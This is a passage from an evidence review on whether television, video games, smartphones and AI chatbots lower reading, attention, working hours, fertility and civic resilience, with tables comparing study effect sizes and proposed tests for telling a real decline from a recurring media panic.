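The fall in Norwegian conscripts' test scores may not reflect a fall in ability. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that arithmetic and vocabulary scores dropped sharply from the mid-1990s. Some researchers blame calculators and an out-of-date word list. A more recent analysis attributes the changes in scores partly to the test itself and partly to young men's abilities becoming more specialised.

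### Can people still concentrate?

Reading a long text takes attention, so a general loss of concentration could explain much of any decline in reading. *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2023) combined the results of 21,291 people in 32 countries who took the same paper test between 1990 and 2021. Test-takers have 20 seconds per line to cross out every letter *d* marked with two dashes among similar characters. Adults' concentration scores rose over the period, and children's stayed level.

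The rise among adults is uncertain, because it disappeared in a check that gave unusual samples less weight. But there is no sign of the collapse in attention spans that people often assume. Children did get faster and make substantially more mistakes. PsyPost's *Selective attention scores of adults have been increasing over generations, study finds* (2024) quotes the researchers' suggestion that children may have become more impulsive when they take tests, which would fit the hasty reading seen in PISA.

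The test takes about ten minutes, usually with nothing else to look at. It shows whether people can concentrate when asked to, which is different from whether they do so at home with a phone on the table. Gloria Mark, a psychologist who observes people at their computers, found that people stayed on one screen for an average of two and a half minutes in 2004 and about 47 seconds in more recent studies. Both findings could be right, because people may be as able to concentrate as ever but do it less.

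A change of habit is less alarming than a loss of ability, since people can break habits. It still reduces practice, and a child who could concentrate on a novel but never does will not become a good reader.

### When television arrived

To find out whether entertainment technology causes a loss of skill, researchers need to compare people who got it at different times for reasons unrelated to their ability. Television allows this comparison because it reached some towns years before others.

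The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied the American case in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008). Some cities had television by the late 1940s, while others got it later because the regulator stopped issuing licences for new stations between 1948 and 1952. They took test scores from 1965 and compared students who had grown up with television before starting school with older students from the same places who had not. An extra year of television before school raised later scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect, but they could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. The benefits seemed largest for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home and for those whose mothers had little schooling.

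*Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (2019), by Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed, follows the spread of cable television in Norway, where some municipalities got commercial channels earlier than others. Boys with more access to these channels as children did worse on the ability test given to conscripts and were less likely to finish upper secondary school. Light entertainment seems to have been the cause. The estimated harm was greatest for boys from educated families, and there was no effect on whether girls finished school.

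The two results probably differ because of what children watched and what they gave up to watch it. An American child in 1950 whose parents spoke little English could hear hours of English conversation on television. Norwegian children already had a public channel with educational programmes, so cable mostly added entertainment, and some of the time spent watching it would otherwise have gone to better television, homework or books. The children's ages also differed. Gentzkow and Shapiro measured exposure before school, when children can't yet read, whereas the Norwegian boys had cable during the years when they would have been practising reading.

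Evidence from Italy supports the content explanation. Silvio Berlusconi's network, which showed almost nothing but entertainment, reached some areas before others in the early 1980s. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei (2019) found in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* that people who could watch it as children were less cognitively sophisticated as adults.

A video feed is more like Norwegian cable than like early American television, because it is mostly entertainment and its users have plenty of other things to watch and read. Cable spread while the Norwegian men with falling IQ scores were growing up, so it could have contributed to the fall. It also did more harm to boys from educated families, which resembles the larger recent fall in PISA scores among better-off students. These parallels make it more believable that entertainment can lower skills, but they don't show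 how much feeds have lowered them.

### Taking the phone away

*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct experiment on phones and attention. The researchers recruited 467 iPhone users aged 18 to 74 and asked them to install an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online with a computer. Half had the block in the first two weeks of the month and the other half in the second two weeks, so each group could be compared with the other.

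To measure attention, the researchers showed participants a stream of photographs that faded into one another, and asked them to press a key for every city but not for the occasional mountain. After two weeks without mobile internet, their attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing. The gain was about a quarter of the difference between healthy adults and adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

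The result is impressive for two weeks, but the trial has weaknesses. Only 57% of participants installed the app, and only a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks, according to the McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Castelo and colleagues note that those who kept to the block for at least ten days had better attention than the others before it began. Everyone also knew what the study was about, and people who have given up the internet for two weeks may try harder on the test.

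If the gain is real, it is evidence that phones had interrupted people's concentration without permanently damaging it, since participants who had used smartphones for years recovered some of it within two weeks. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* explains that experiments on whether a phone distracts people merely by lying nearby have had mixed results. The improvement may therefore have come from using the phone less, although participants also slept more and spent more time with other people.

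Studies of school phone bans come closer to measuring skill than studies of attention do. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) compared results at English secondary schools before and after they banned phones. Scores in the exams taken at 16 rose by 0.06 standard deviations, and by 0.14 among the weakest students. Dany Kessel and colleagues (2020) made the same comparison in Sweden, found no gain, and could rule out even a small one.

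Newer studies are slightly more favourable to bans. David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) studied a large school district in Florida, where a ban first led to more suspensions. In its second year, test scores rose by about one percentile, partly because fewer students missed school without permission. Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 students at colleges in India, some of whom had to hand in their phones at the start of class. Those students' grades rose by 0.09 standard deviations, with larger gains among weaker students.

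In PISA 2025, nearly half of students in OECD countries attended schools that banned phones on the premises, up from 34% in 2022. About 27% of students in those schools reported that devices often distracted classmates, compared with 32% in schools that had neither a ban nor guidelines for particular subjects. But science scores in schools with such policies were similar or lower in most countries. Schools with the worst problems may have been the quickest to introduce bans, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the Indian trial.

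School phone bans also don't restrict use in the evening. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English secondary schools and found that pupils at those with strict phone rules used their phones less during school hours, but not detectably less overall.

The best estimate of the effect of heavy all-day use comes from a Chinese university. In *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence* (2024), Panle Jia Barwick and colleagues matched students' records with data on their use of phone apps. The university had assigned roommates at random, and the government had limited gaming by minors, which affected some students' friends. This let the researchers separate the effect of phone use from the traits of heavy users. Raising a student's app use by one standard deviation lowered their grades by 0.36 standard deviations. Heavy users spent less time in study halls and missed more lectures,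 so the harm seems to have come mainly from phone use replacing study.

### Help from AI

Deskilling through convenience, such as letting a chatbot do the homework, would lower test scores even if every feed disappeared.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with only their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a chatbot that gave hints prepared with teachers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without it, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only books and notes. The chatbot users had evidently been getting answers instead of learning how to find them. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and did little or no harm to exam scores.

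Trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had mixed results. Google DeepMind found that eight weeks of teacher-led use in Sierra Leone raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found that a learning website produced small gains, which were similar with or without its AI tutor, and that students seldom used the tutor. Liu and colleagues found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations. The results may differ because of whether a teacher made sure that students did the thinking, but the trials also differed in the students' ages, the subjects and the software.

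In PISA 2025, 46% of students in OECD countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. In most countries, students who did not use them for particular schoolwork tasks outscored those who did, though this may be because weaker students need more help. Chatbots can't have caused most of the decline, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, but they could have contributed to the last 14 points lost in reading.

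### Other explanations

The pandemic cannot have started the fall in reading, which began after 2012. It may have made the fall in scores worse, especially in mathematics, where the average stayed close to its 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. But the countries that closed their schools for the longest did not lose the most afterwards. Sweden had no closures in the spring of 2020 and lost 21 points in reading between 2022 and 2025, while Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks and had no significant change. Student absence may matter more than school closures. The share of fourth-grade students who missed school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

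The evidence on schools is mixed. Teachers reported spending 16% of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018, but students said their science lessons had become more orderly since 2015. Migration is a weaker explanation, because the OECD found that changes in who takes the test do not account for the overall decline.

Students in most countries also said they had put less effort into the 2025 test than students did in 2018 or 2022. The fall in scores could therefore reflect tiredness or carelessness rather than lower ability, but the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* finds little support for this. Students who took the reading test in the first hour, when they were fresh, usually showed an even steeper decline since 2018 than students in general. Students were also slightly less likely than before to give the same answer to every item in a questionnaire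 that contained contradictory statements. Tiredness is an unlikely cause, but it would take a different kind of test to tell whether students were unable to answer hard questions or didn't try to.

Interest in learning has weakened too. Countries where fewer students described themselves as curious about many things tended to lose more in reading, with a correlation of 0.54. Changes in curiosity therefore statistically account for about 29% of the differences between countries in reading decline, but they could be a result of poor reading as well as a cause.

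If entertainment replaced books, the decline in reading for pleasure may be how entertainment technology did its harm, rather than a rival explanation. In PISA's 2018 survey, more students than in 2009 said that they read only if they have to. Among Americans aged 15 and over, the share who read for pleasure on an average day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023, according to an analysis of time-use diaries by Jessica Bone and colleagues (2025). The decline was under way before most people had a smartphone, so feeds can't have started it, but television, games and the early internet were already competing with books for people's free time.

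### How much of the fall phones could explain

PISA's designers set its scale so that one standard deviation was about 100 points. The 28-point fall in reading between 2015 and 2025 is therefore about 0.28 standard deviations, which can be compared with the effects of removing phones from school.

| Study | Change | Effect, in standard deviations | Same effect in PISA points | Share of the fall in reading |
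|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessel and colleagues | Bans in Swedish schools | None found | 0 | 0% |
| Figlio and Özek | Ban in Florida, second year | 0.03 | 3 | 10% |
| Beland and Murphy | Bans in English schools | 0.06 | 6 | 23% |
| Sungu and colleagues | Handing in phones at Indian colleges | 0.09 | 9 | 31% |

These are high estimates of the share due to phones, because they assume that no student had a phone in class in 2015 and that every student had one in 2025. Most teenagers in rich countries already had a smartphone in 2015, and many schools have banned phones since. The studies also measured grades and exam results in several subjects, not just reading. Phones in the classroom probably explain well under a third of the fall, and perhaps almost none of it.

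Phone use at home could explain more of the decline. If teenagers' use rose by half a standard deviation over the decade, and the Chinese estimate applies to their reading, scores would fall by 0.18 standard deviations, or 18 points, which is nearly two-thirds of the total decline. If use rose by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the loss would be under 4 points, or about 13% of the decline. Nobody has measured the rise on that scale, and the Chinese estimate may not apply to reading, because university grades depend partly on attending lectures, which a reading test does not measure.

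The decline since 2022 is harder to explain this way. Reading scores fell by 14 points in those three years, half the decade's total decline, while leisure time on devices also fell. If the effect depended only on hours of use, it would have raised scores slightly.

An effect that builds up over a childhood could behave differently, and a two-week block or a ban in its second year cannot test for it. The students who took the test in 2025 were born in about 2009 and had phones and tablets around them for most of the years when they were learning to read, whereas those tested in 2015 were already at school when the first iPhone went on sale. The later group could have read less at the age of eight and still be doing worse at 15 as a result, even if they had recently cut down on their device use.

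## Effects on work, births and a society's response to crises

A society could weaken even if its people read and concentrated as well as ever, because they might work less, have too few children or stop cooperating in emergencies. Economists have looked for such effects from the spread of video games, television and smartphones.

### Games and working hours

Between 2004–2007 and 2014–2017, paid work by American men aged 21 to 30 fell from 38.4 to 36.6 hours a week, while their recreational computing, mostly video games, rose from 3.3 to 6.1 hours. The extra computer time could have caused the fall in work or resulted from it, since a man who loses his job has more time to play. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate how much improvements in games had reduced the hours young men worked, using a national survey in which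 each person reports how they spent one whole day.

Their calculation has four steps:

1. They estimated what people do with extra free time by comparing groups that had more or less of it, largely because jobs were scarcer in some states and industries than in others. When young men had 1% more leisure, they spent about 2.5% more time on computing. For older men the figure was about 1.4%.
2. They predicted how much computing would have grown if games had stayed as attractive as before. As a yardstick they took the time people spend eating, sleeping and on personal care, which they assumed had not become more enjoyable. The prediction was 22%, but the actual growth was 60% on the logarithmic scale they use. They put the remaining 38% down to better games and computers.
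3. They converted this into a rise in the value of free time. Computing made up 7.8% of young men's leisure. They also needed a measure of how slowly an extra hour loses value as people get more leisure, which they estimated at 1.19. The value of free time therefore rose by 0.078 × 38.3% ÷ 1.19, or about 2.5%.
4. A rise in the value of free time affects work like an equal cut in pay. Earlier research suggests that a 1% pay cut reduces hours by about 0.86%, so the 2.5% rise reduces them by about 2.2%.

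That is about 50 minutes a week, or nearly half the decline in young men's hours over the period. Better computing did not reduce older men's hours, so it also accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gap that opened between the two groups. Other plausible values for the numbers in the last two steps give estimates from 1.5% to 5.2%. It is reassuring that the method does not attribute every fall in work to games. When young men's hours dropped by about 10% in the Great Recession, it attributed only about a tenth of the drop to better computing.

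A 2.2% cut in the paid work done by men in their twenties would matter little to a whole economy. If they do an eighth of a country's paid work, the total falls by less than 0.3%.

The finding that extra leisure goes disproportionately to games is more worrying for the long run. Young men without jobs spent 5.4 hours a week on recreational computing in 2004–2007 and 12 hours a decade later. Aguiar and colleagues point out that if playing builds a habit or a skill, a recession could leave some men less willing to work after jobs return. That would be the kind of feedback that turned decline into collapse in the toy model. But the survey records only one day per person, so it can't show whether this happens.

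### Did games lure men out of work?

The calculation treats any general change in taste as an improvement in games. *Xboxes and Ex-workers?* (Kimbrough, 2019) argues that tastes changed instead, because it became more acceptable for men without jobs to keep gaming into their twenties. Men born after 1985 played about as much at 23 as men born slightly earlier had at 21, but the difference between the two groups had shrunk by age 25. The increase was concentrated among men living with their parents, who went from about two hours a week to more than six, while other men stayed under three.

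Kimbrough also found that men had cut their television time by at least as much as they increased their gaming. If games only replaced television, they took no time away from work. Aguiar and colleagues tested whether people play less when they watch more television by looking at days with major sports broadcasts. People watched about 11 minutes more television on those days but did not play any less. So television does not seem to displace games from one day to the next, though men could still have switched from television to games over a decade.

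The strongest evidence against the idea that games lure men out of work is that men play only slightly more soon after leaving a job. Employed men played 3.0 hours a week. Men who had left work within the previous few months and were not looking for another job played 4.1 hours, and those out of the labour force for longer played 10.4. Men who quit to play games should have played heavily from the start. The figures fit better with games making it easier to stay out of work, but the samples are small, and men who stay out for a long time may be ill or have given up hope of a job.

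Employment has not closely followed the quality of games either. Between 2000 and 2016, the share of young men with jobs fell by about ten percentage points in the United States but rose slightly in Japan, according to The Week's *The great video game scare of 2017*. The Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work* reports that American men in their twenties worked an average of 33 hours a week in January 2004. Their average fell to 29 hours after the recession, then partly recovered. By 2019, American men aged 25 to 34 had regained most of the employment they lost in the recession, even though games kept improving. Games may have reduced young men's hours somewhat, but the demand for workers seems to have mattered much more.

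### Soap operas and smaller families

Miller and Yudkowsky both expected entertainment to take the place of having children. The best-known evidence that television lowers births comes from Brazil, where the network Globo reached some areas years before others. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) found that women in areas with Globo had significantly fewer children. Globo dominated the production of *novelas*, soap operas that portrayed families much smaller than real Brazilian ones.

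La Ferrara and colleagues argue that television lowered births partly through the content of the novelas, and not just by giving couples something else to do. They cite the plots and the names that parents gave their children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women were stopping after fewer children. These women seem to have copied the families on screen, or decided that a small family was respectable. Viewers who want fewer children after watching a drama have changed their minds about family life, which is different from preferring the drama to having children.

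### The iPhone and American births

Births per 1,000 American women aged 15 to 44 stayed between about 65 and 70 from 1980 to 2007, then fell to 54 by 2024. The iPhone went on sale in June 2007, and until February 2011 it worked only with the phone company AT&T. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (2026), Myers and Hooper used this restriction to compare 914 counties where AT&T's mobile internet reached over 90% of people with 1,399 where it reached under 10%.

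The study used two methods to make the counties comparable. One gave more weight to low-coverage counties with similar populations, and the other to those whose births had followed a similar path before 2008. Access to the iPhone reduced births by an estimated 4.5% to 8.0% at ages 15 to 19 and 3.2% to 6.6% at ages 20 to 24. Scaled up to the whole country, this effect would explain between a third and a half of the decline in the birth rate from 2007 to 2011.

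Evidence from other networks suggests that births did not fall simply because places with good phone coverage were changing anyway. ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026) explains that Verizon and Sprint also had strong networks but no iPhone, and did not sell phones with Google's rival Android software until late 2009. Their coverage made no difference to young women's births in 2008 and 2009. By 2011, when births could reflect the arrival of Android phones on those networks, teenage births were falling in the areas they covered too.

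That is good evidence that smartphones had an effect, but the size of the effect is in doubt. People in the AT&T counties were far more likely to live in urban areas, and the method that matched populations effectively relied on only 77 comparison counties. When Myers and Hooper pretended that the iPhone had arrived in 2006, that method found a fall of about 4% at ages 20 to 24, slightly more than it found for the real launch. The other method mostly passed this test. Neither method explains why there was no effect among Black women.

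The effect on each couple would also have to be large, because few people owned an iPhone. By a rough calculation in the paper, couples aged 20 to 24 with at least one iPhone owner would need to have 14% to 37% fewer births. The researchers reply that a phone can also affect people who don't own one, for example if a group of friends stops holding parties.

### Pleasure, contraception and later partners

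The county comparison does not show why births fell. Myers and Hooper suggest that phones took time away from meeting people, made pornography more available, and gave people information about contraception and abortion. Only the first two resemble wirehead collapse. National surveys allow a rough check on these two, because both should make sex less common.

| Age | Estimated effect of the iPhone on births, 2008–2011 | Women who had sex in the past month, 2002 | The same, 2017–2019 |
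|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% to −8.0% | 24% | 25% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% to −6.6% | 59% | 54% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% to −1.3% | 75% | 61% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% to −3.6% | 75% | 65% |

The estimated effect on births doesn't match the decline in sex across age groups. The effect was largest among teenagers, who were having sex about as often as before, and smallest among women in their late twenties, for whom sex had become much less common. The share of teenagers who used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84% to 94%. Phones may have contributed to that rise, but these figures cover a longer period than the birth data and can't be used to separate the effect of phones from that of better contraceptives.

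If better contraception explains much of the fall in teenage births, the fall is a poor example of artificial rewards displacing children. A 17-year-old who avoids an unplanned pregnancy has not chosen online videos over having a child, and she may be more likely to finish school.

There is still evidence that phones have displaced time with other people. Americans aged 15 to 19 spent 141 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 43 minutes in 2024. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *Wide and Shallow*, argue that people have exchanged a few close relationships for many weak ones, so fewer couples form and those that do are less stable. They compared rugged American counties with flat ones, since hills make mobile networks harder to build. An extra ten percentage points of fast mobile coverage was associated with an additional 9.8-percentage-point fall in teenage births between 2003 and 2018.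 However, hills can also affect which jobs a county has and who moves away, so this comparison is less convincing than one based on a phone company's contract.

One paper's mathematical model attributes 43% of the fall in American fertility since 2007 to cheaper phones. The model's settings were chosen to fit the same trends in births and time use, so its close fit is weak evidence that the mechanism is right. The paper attributes about 70% of the fall in children per American adult to fewer people being married. But it also cites research from Finland, where about three-quarters of the fall in first births since 2010 occurred among couples who already lived together, so later partnering cannot be the main explanation there.

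Some couples want fewer children regardless of their phone use. Myers and Hooper cite the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine, who concluded in 2025 that younger generations have different priorities and that phones are one of several possible causes. Housing and childcare costs do not readily explain the sudden decline in American births, though they could still keep births low. South Korea has spent about $270 billion since 2006 to encourage births, but its fertility has largely continued to fall.

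Phones also arrived too late to explain why fertility in rich countries fell below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman. Fertility in the typical OECD country was already down to 1.71 by 2007, and it reached 1.44 in 2023. If phones caused 43% of the drop between those years, which is the model's estimate for the United States, fertility without them would be about 1.56. Ignoring migration, each generation would be about 74% as large as the last, compared with 69% now. That difference would add up over a century, but most of the shortfall would remain.

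### Italian television and civic life

A society's response to a crisis depends partly on whether people will make sacrifices for strangers. Berlusconi's television network in Italy provides the closest thing to a test of whether entertainment weakens that willingness. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people who had access to the network as children were less civic-minded as adults.

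People with early access were also more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran for office in 1994, and the effect lasted for five elections. The network offered nothing educational or political until 1990, according to the American Economic Association, so its programmes of the 1980s can't have persuaded them directly. The effect came mostly from the heaviest viewers, the very young and the elderly. Childhood viewing can't explain how the elderly voted, but they may have stayed loyal to the channels once these began to show news.

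The loss of civic-mindedness is more relevant to a crisis than the votes for Berlusconi. Voters had many reasons to be tired of the old parties, so a vote for him is not evidence that somebody would behave badly in an emergency. Durante, Luigi Guiso and Giorgio Gulino reported in 2021 that when Covid-19 reached Italy, people cut their travel more in provinces with a stronger civic culture. Together, the two studies suggest that entertainment could weaken a society's response to a crisis by making people less civic-minded, but neither followed the same people through that whole sequence. Provinces also differ in civic culture for reasons that predate television by centuries.

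### What resilience depends on

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide a society's protection into prevention, response and resilience. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global disaster from killing everyone. Their "resilience" covers only the last stage, whereas civilisational resilience, as used here, also includes much of the response. Adapted to permanent collapse, their reasoning gives:

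P(collapse) = P(disaster starts) × P(it becomes global) × P(society never recovers)

Each chance assumes that the previous stage has already happened. If the chances over a century were 50%, 10% and 10%, to use invented numbers, the chance of collapse would be 0.5%. If artificial rewards made one stage a fifth more likely, this would rise to 0.6%. If they made all three a fifth more likely, it would rise by 73%, to about 0.86%. Small losses across a whole society could therefore matter more than they appear to when studied one at a time.

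Different tasks depend on different people, as a pandemic illustrates:

| Stage | Task | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keep dangerous viruses inside laboratories | A few specialists and strict inspectors |
| Response | Design a vaccine | A few specialists, with money and factories behind them |
| Response | Get people to isolate and take the vaccine | Trust, competent institutions and enough general skill to follow advice |
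| Recovery | Keep food, water and power going when many workers are ill | Practical skills that many people share, and stores of supplies |

Average skill matters most for tasks that nearly everyone must do. A family that can't understand a warning about contaminated water is in danger however good the country's engineers are. The ordinary citizen's skill hardly matters directly for designing a vaccine.

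But a country has to recruit its specialists from the general population. If ability follows a bell curve, about 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above the average. If everyone's ability fell by 0.28 standard deviations, the size of the fall in reading scores, only about 1.1% would still reach the old standard, halving the pool of potential specialists. This calculation is pessimistic because the weakest readers' scores fell furthest, and a score on a school test is not the same as a talent for engineering. A country also needs only a small fraction of its ablest people to run its power grid, so it could make up the loss by training and paying those specialists better.

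Low birth rates also reduce the pool, but slowly. Fewer births in 2010 would not reduce the number of experienced nurses until the 2030s. An ageing population also has more people vulnerable to epidemics and heatwaves, and fewer young workers to look after them.

### The missing measurement

No study appears to have measured whether artificial rewards make a society less able to survive a severe shock. Such shocks are rare and researchers can't impose them on countries as an experiment, so they have to use indirect measures such as working hours, births and civic attitudes, none of which shows how well a society would cope.

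Even measures designed to assess crisis preparedness can mislead. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness in 2019, yet more than a million Americans died of Covid-19. In *The Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and territories and found that preparedness scores did little to predict infection rates, but places where people trusted their government and each other had fewer infections.

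A society's technical power can also rise while its people's average skill falls. By 2020, reading scores in rich countries had been falling for several years. That year, researchers designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators authorised it before the end of the year, though millions of people in those countries refused to take it.

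## What evidence would tell a real decline from an old fear

Falling reading scores could result from wirehead collapse, but also from poor schooling or carelessness on the test. Evidence can settle the disagreement only where the two views predict different results. In the table, "real decline" means that artificial rewards are making people less capable. "Old fear" means that people are worrying as they always have, but the products have little effect on anyone's abilities.

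| Test | A real decline predicts | An old fear predicts | Data that would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered arrival | Skills fall in each place after the product arrives there | Skills follow the same path in early and late places | Dates of network coverage or app launches, matched to test scores |
| Dose assigned by chance | People assigned more use lose more skill | The amount of use makes no difference | Trials with several time limits that test reading and attention |
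| Removal | Skills recover, or stay low if the damage lasts | Nothing changes | Test scores for several years after a ban |
| Identical questions | Fewer people answer the same questions correctly | Opinions of the young get worse, but their answers don't | Unpublished questions that examiners reuse for decades |
| Feedback | People who lose skill then find the products harder to resist | Skill has no effect on later use | Trials that improve some children's reading, then log everyone's screen time |
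| Recovery from shocks | Places with heavy use take longer to recover | Recovery times are similar | School attendance and public services after comparable storms or epidemics |

Researchers can test whether a product lowers capability by comparing places that got it at different times, assigning people different amounts of use, taking it away, or asking the same test questions over the years. The only evidence that bears on collapse is whether lost capability causes further losses and how well a civilisation recovers from shocks, and researchers have hardly studied either.

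If skills recover after a product is banned, the product was probably suppressing them. If skills don't change, the product may have been harmless, or it may have done permanent damage. To tell which, researchers would also need to know whether skills fell when the product arrived.

In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress has given 13-year-olds much the same kind of reading test since 1971. Their average score rose from 255 that year to 263 in 2012, then fell to 256 in 2023. Opinions of the young don't affect the scores, so nostalgia can't explain the fall, but the scores don't show what caused it.

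Researchers could test for the feedback by giving extra reading lessons to a randomly chosen half of a group of eight-year-olds, then comparing how much time the two halves spend on feeds at 12. If the children who had the lessons spent less time on feeds, that would suggest that capability protects people from temptation and that losing it leaves them more exposed. Finding that weak readers spend more time on feeds wouldn't be enough, because either could cause the other.

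The toy model shows why recovery times are worth measuring. Suppose a shock pushes capability a small distance *x* below its usual level. Without the feedback, the gap closes at the same rate however attractive artificial rewards are:

dx/dt = −rx

With the feedback, a fall of *x* in capability also reduces practice by about *ax*, where *a* is the attraction of artificial rewards. This cancels part of the recovery:

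dx/dt = −r(1 − a)x

Recovery then takes a third longer when *a* is 0.25, twice as long when it is 0.5, and ten times as long when it is 0.9. A society could therefore have fairly normal test scores and still be getting slower to recover. Comparable shocks are hard to find in practice. Storms are probably the best candidates, since their paths are partly a matter of luck, but a researcher would still have to allow for differences in wealth between the places they hit.

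### A check against radio, comics and television

These tests would be of little use if they also flagged harmless media as harmful. Applying them to earlier media panics gives a rough check of their specificity, the share of harmless cases they correctly identify as harmless.

Mary Preston's 1941 study of radio and cinema would not have counted as evidence under these tests, because children who were already nervous may have been more drawn to crime dramas. Radio reached some areas before others, but nobody seems to have compared children's skills between them. Comic books went on sale across the United States at about the same time, so that comparison was not possible. Fredric Wertham based his case against comics largely on his young patients' accounts, and in 2012 the comics scholar Carol Tilley reported that he had altered and exaggerated them. These tests would not have shown a decline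 caused by radio or comics, but mostly because there was too little data.

Television is harder to judge. The American data on its early arrival would have suggested no harm, but the Norwegian and Italian studies of entertainment television would have suggested some. So would a study of a Canadian town that researchers called Notel, which had no television reception until 1973. Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues found that the town's younger pupils read more fluently than pupils in two similar towns that already had television. Two years after television arrived, the advantage had disappeared.

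If entertainment television did slightly lower some children's skills, these alarms were accurate about harm but false as predictions of collapse, since Norway, Italy and Canada all kept functioning. The tests therefore pass this check only if people don't treat evidence that a technology lowers skills as a forecast of collapse.

Running many tests also creates false alarms. If researchers applied all six tests to three harmless media, and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Requiring both the staggered-arrival and assigned-dose tests to show harm would reduce the chance of a false alarm to under 1% across the three media. But if each test had only a 50% chance of detecting a real but modest harm, researchers who required both would miss it three times out of four.

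Parents' testimony is weak evidence for telling a real decline from an old fear, because parents would probably have condemned radio too. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and his research colleague Zach Rausch report that 62% of American parents wished TikTok had never been invented, the same share as for guns. They argue that these parents are unlike those who panicked over comics, because they are describing changes in their own children and not crimes in the news. But parents in the 1930s could also watch their own children sitting by the radio, and many of them were alarmed. Parents' observations can still help researchers decide what to look for.

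### Effort, format and missing students

Computer-based tests can record response times, which can help to separate students who couldn't answer from those who didn't try. Researchers choose a time for each question that is too short for anyone to have read it, and treat faster answers as guesses. They can then see how much of a fall in scores remains among students who were trying.

Response times also put a rough limit on how much of the decline hasty reading could explain. By the OECD's figures, the share of hasty readers rose by about four percentage points between 2018 and 2025. Even if every additional hasty reader lost 100 points by rushing, the average would fall by only about 4 points. But a student who reads slowly without much interest would not show up in this measure.

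Paying students is a more direct method. In a 2019 study, Uri Gneezy and colleagues gave some students $25 just before a 25-question mathematics test and took back a dollar for each question they missed. American students did better when they were paid, but students in Shanghai did not. The researchers estimated that full effort would have raised the American PISA mathematics score by 22 to 24 points.

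That is a large effect, but it explains a decline only if effort has been falling. To test whether it has, examiners could pay a randomly chosen group of students in each round of PISA. If payment brought out full effort, the paid group's scores would reflect ability. For example, if unpaid students' scores fell by 28 points and paid students' by 20, about 8 points of the unpaid students' decline would be due to falling effort.

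Changing a test's format can create a false trend. Most countries moved PISA from paper to computers in 2015, and in 2018 the reading test began adjusting its difficulty to each student. The move to computers can't easily explain a decline measured from 2015, but the 2018 change might have contributed. The standard solution is a bridge study, in which examiners randomly give some students the old version and others the new one. American officials did this when they revised their long-running reading test in 2004.

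Absences on test day can hide a decline in scores or exaggerate it. Suppose absences rise from 10% to 15% of students, and the absent students would have scored 60 points below the others. The published average would be 6 points too high in the earlier year and 9 in the later one, hiding 3 points of decline. Researchers can use school records to estimate what the absent students would have scored. Without records, they can at least repeat the calculation with optimistic and pessimistic guesses and report both results.

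### Short trials and lone quitters

People who give up social media may feel worse before they feel better. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average improvement of 0.088 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and Rausch cite a reanalysis that split the experiments by length. Those shorter than a week made people feel worse by 0.175 standard deviations, while longer ones made them feel better by 0.156. This supports the idea of withdrawal, but critics of Ferguson's result chose to divide the experiments this way after seeing the data.

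School phone bans show a similar pattern over a longer period. Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, studied American schools that made students lock their phones in pouches, comparing schools that started at different times. Location signals and teachers' reports confirmed that students used their phones much less. The effect on well-being was negative in the first year but positive in later years, so a one-year evaluation would have missed the benefit.

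Average effects on test scores stayed close to zero throughout, with modest gains in high schools and small losses in middle schools. This is some of the best evidence from a removal test, and it favours the sceptics. But the phone pouches, like other school bans, don't restrict evening use.

Even a long trial can mislead if it removes one person from a platform while everyone else stays. A teenager who quits alone may lose touch with friends, and that loss could hide a benefit that would appear if they all quit together. Researchers can address this by randomising groups of friends instead of individuals.

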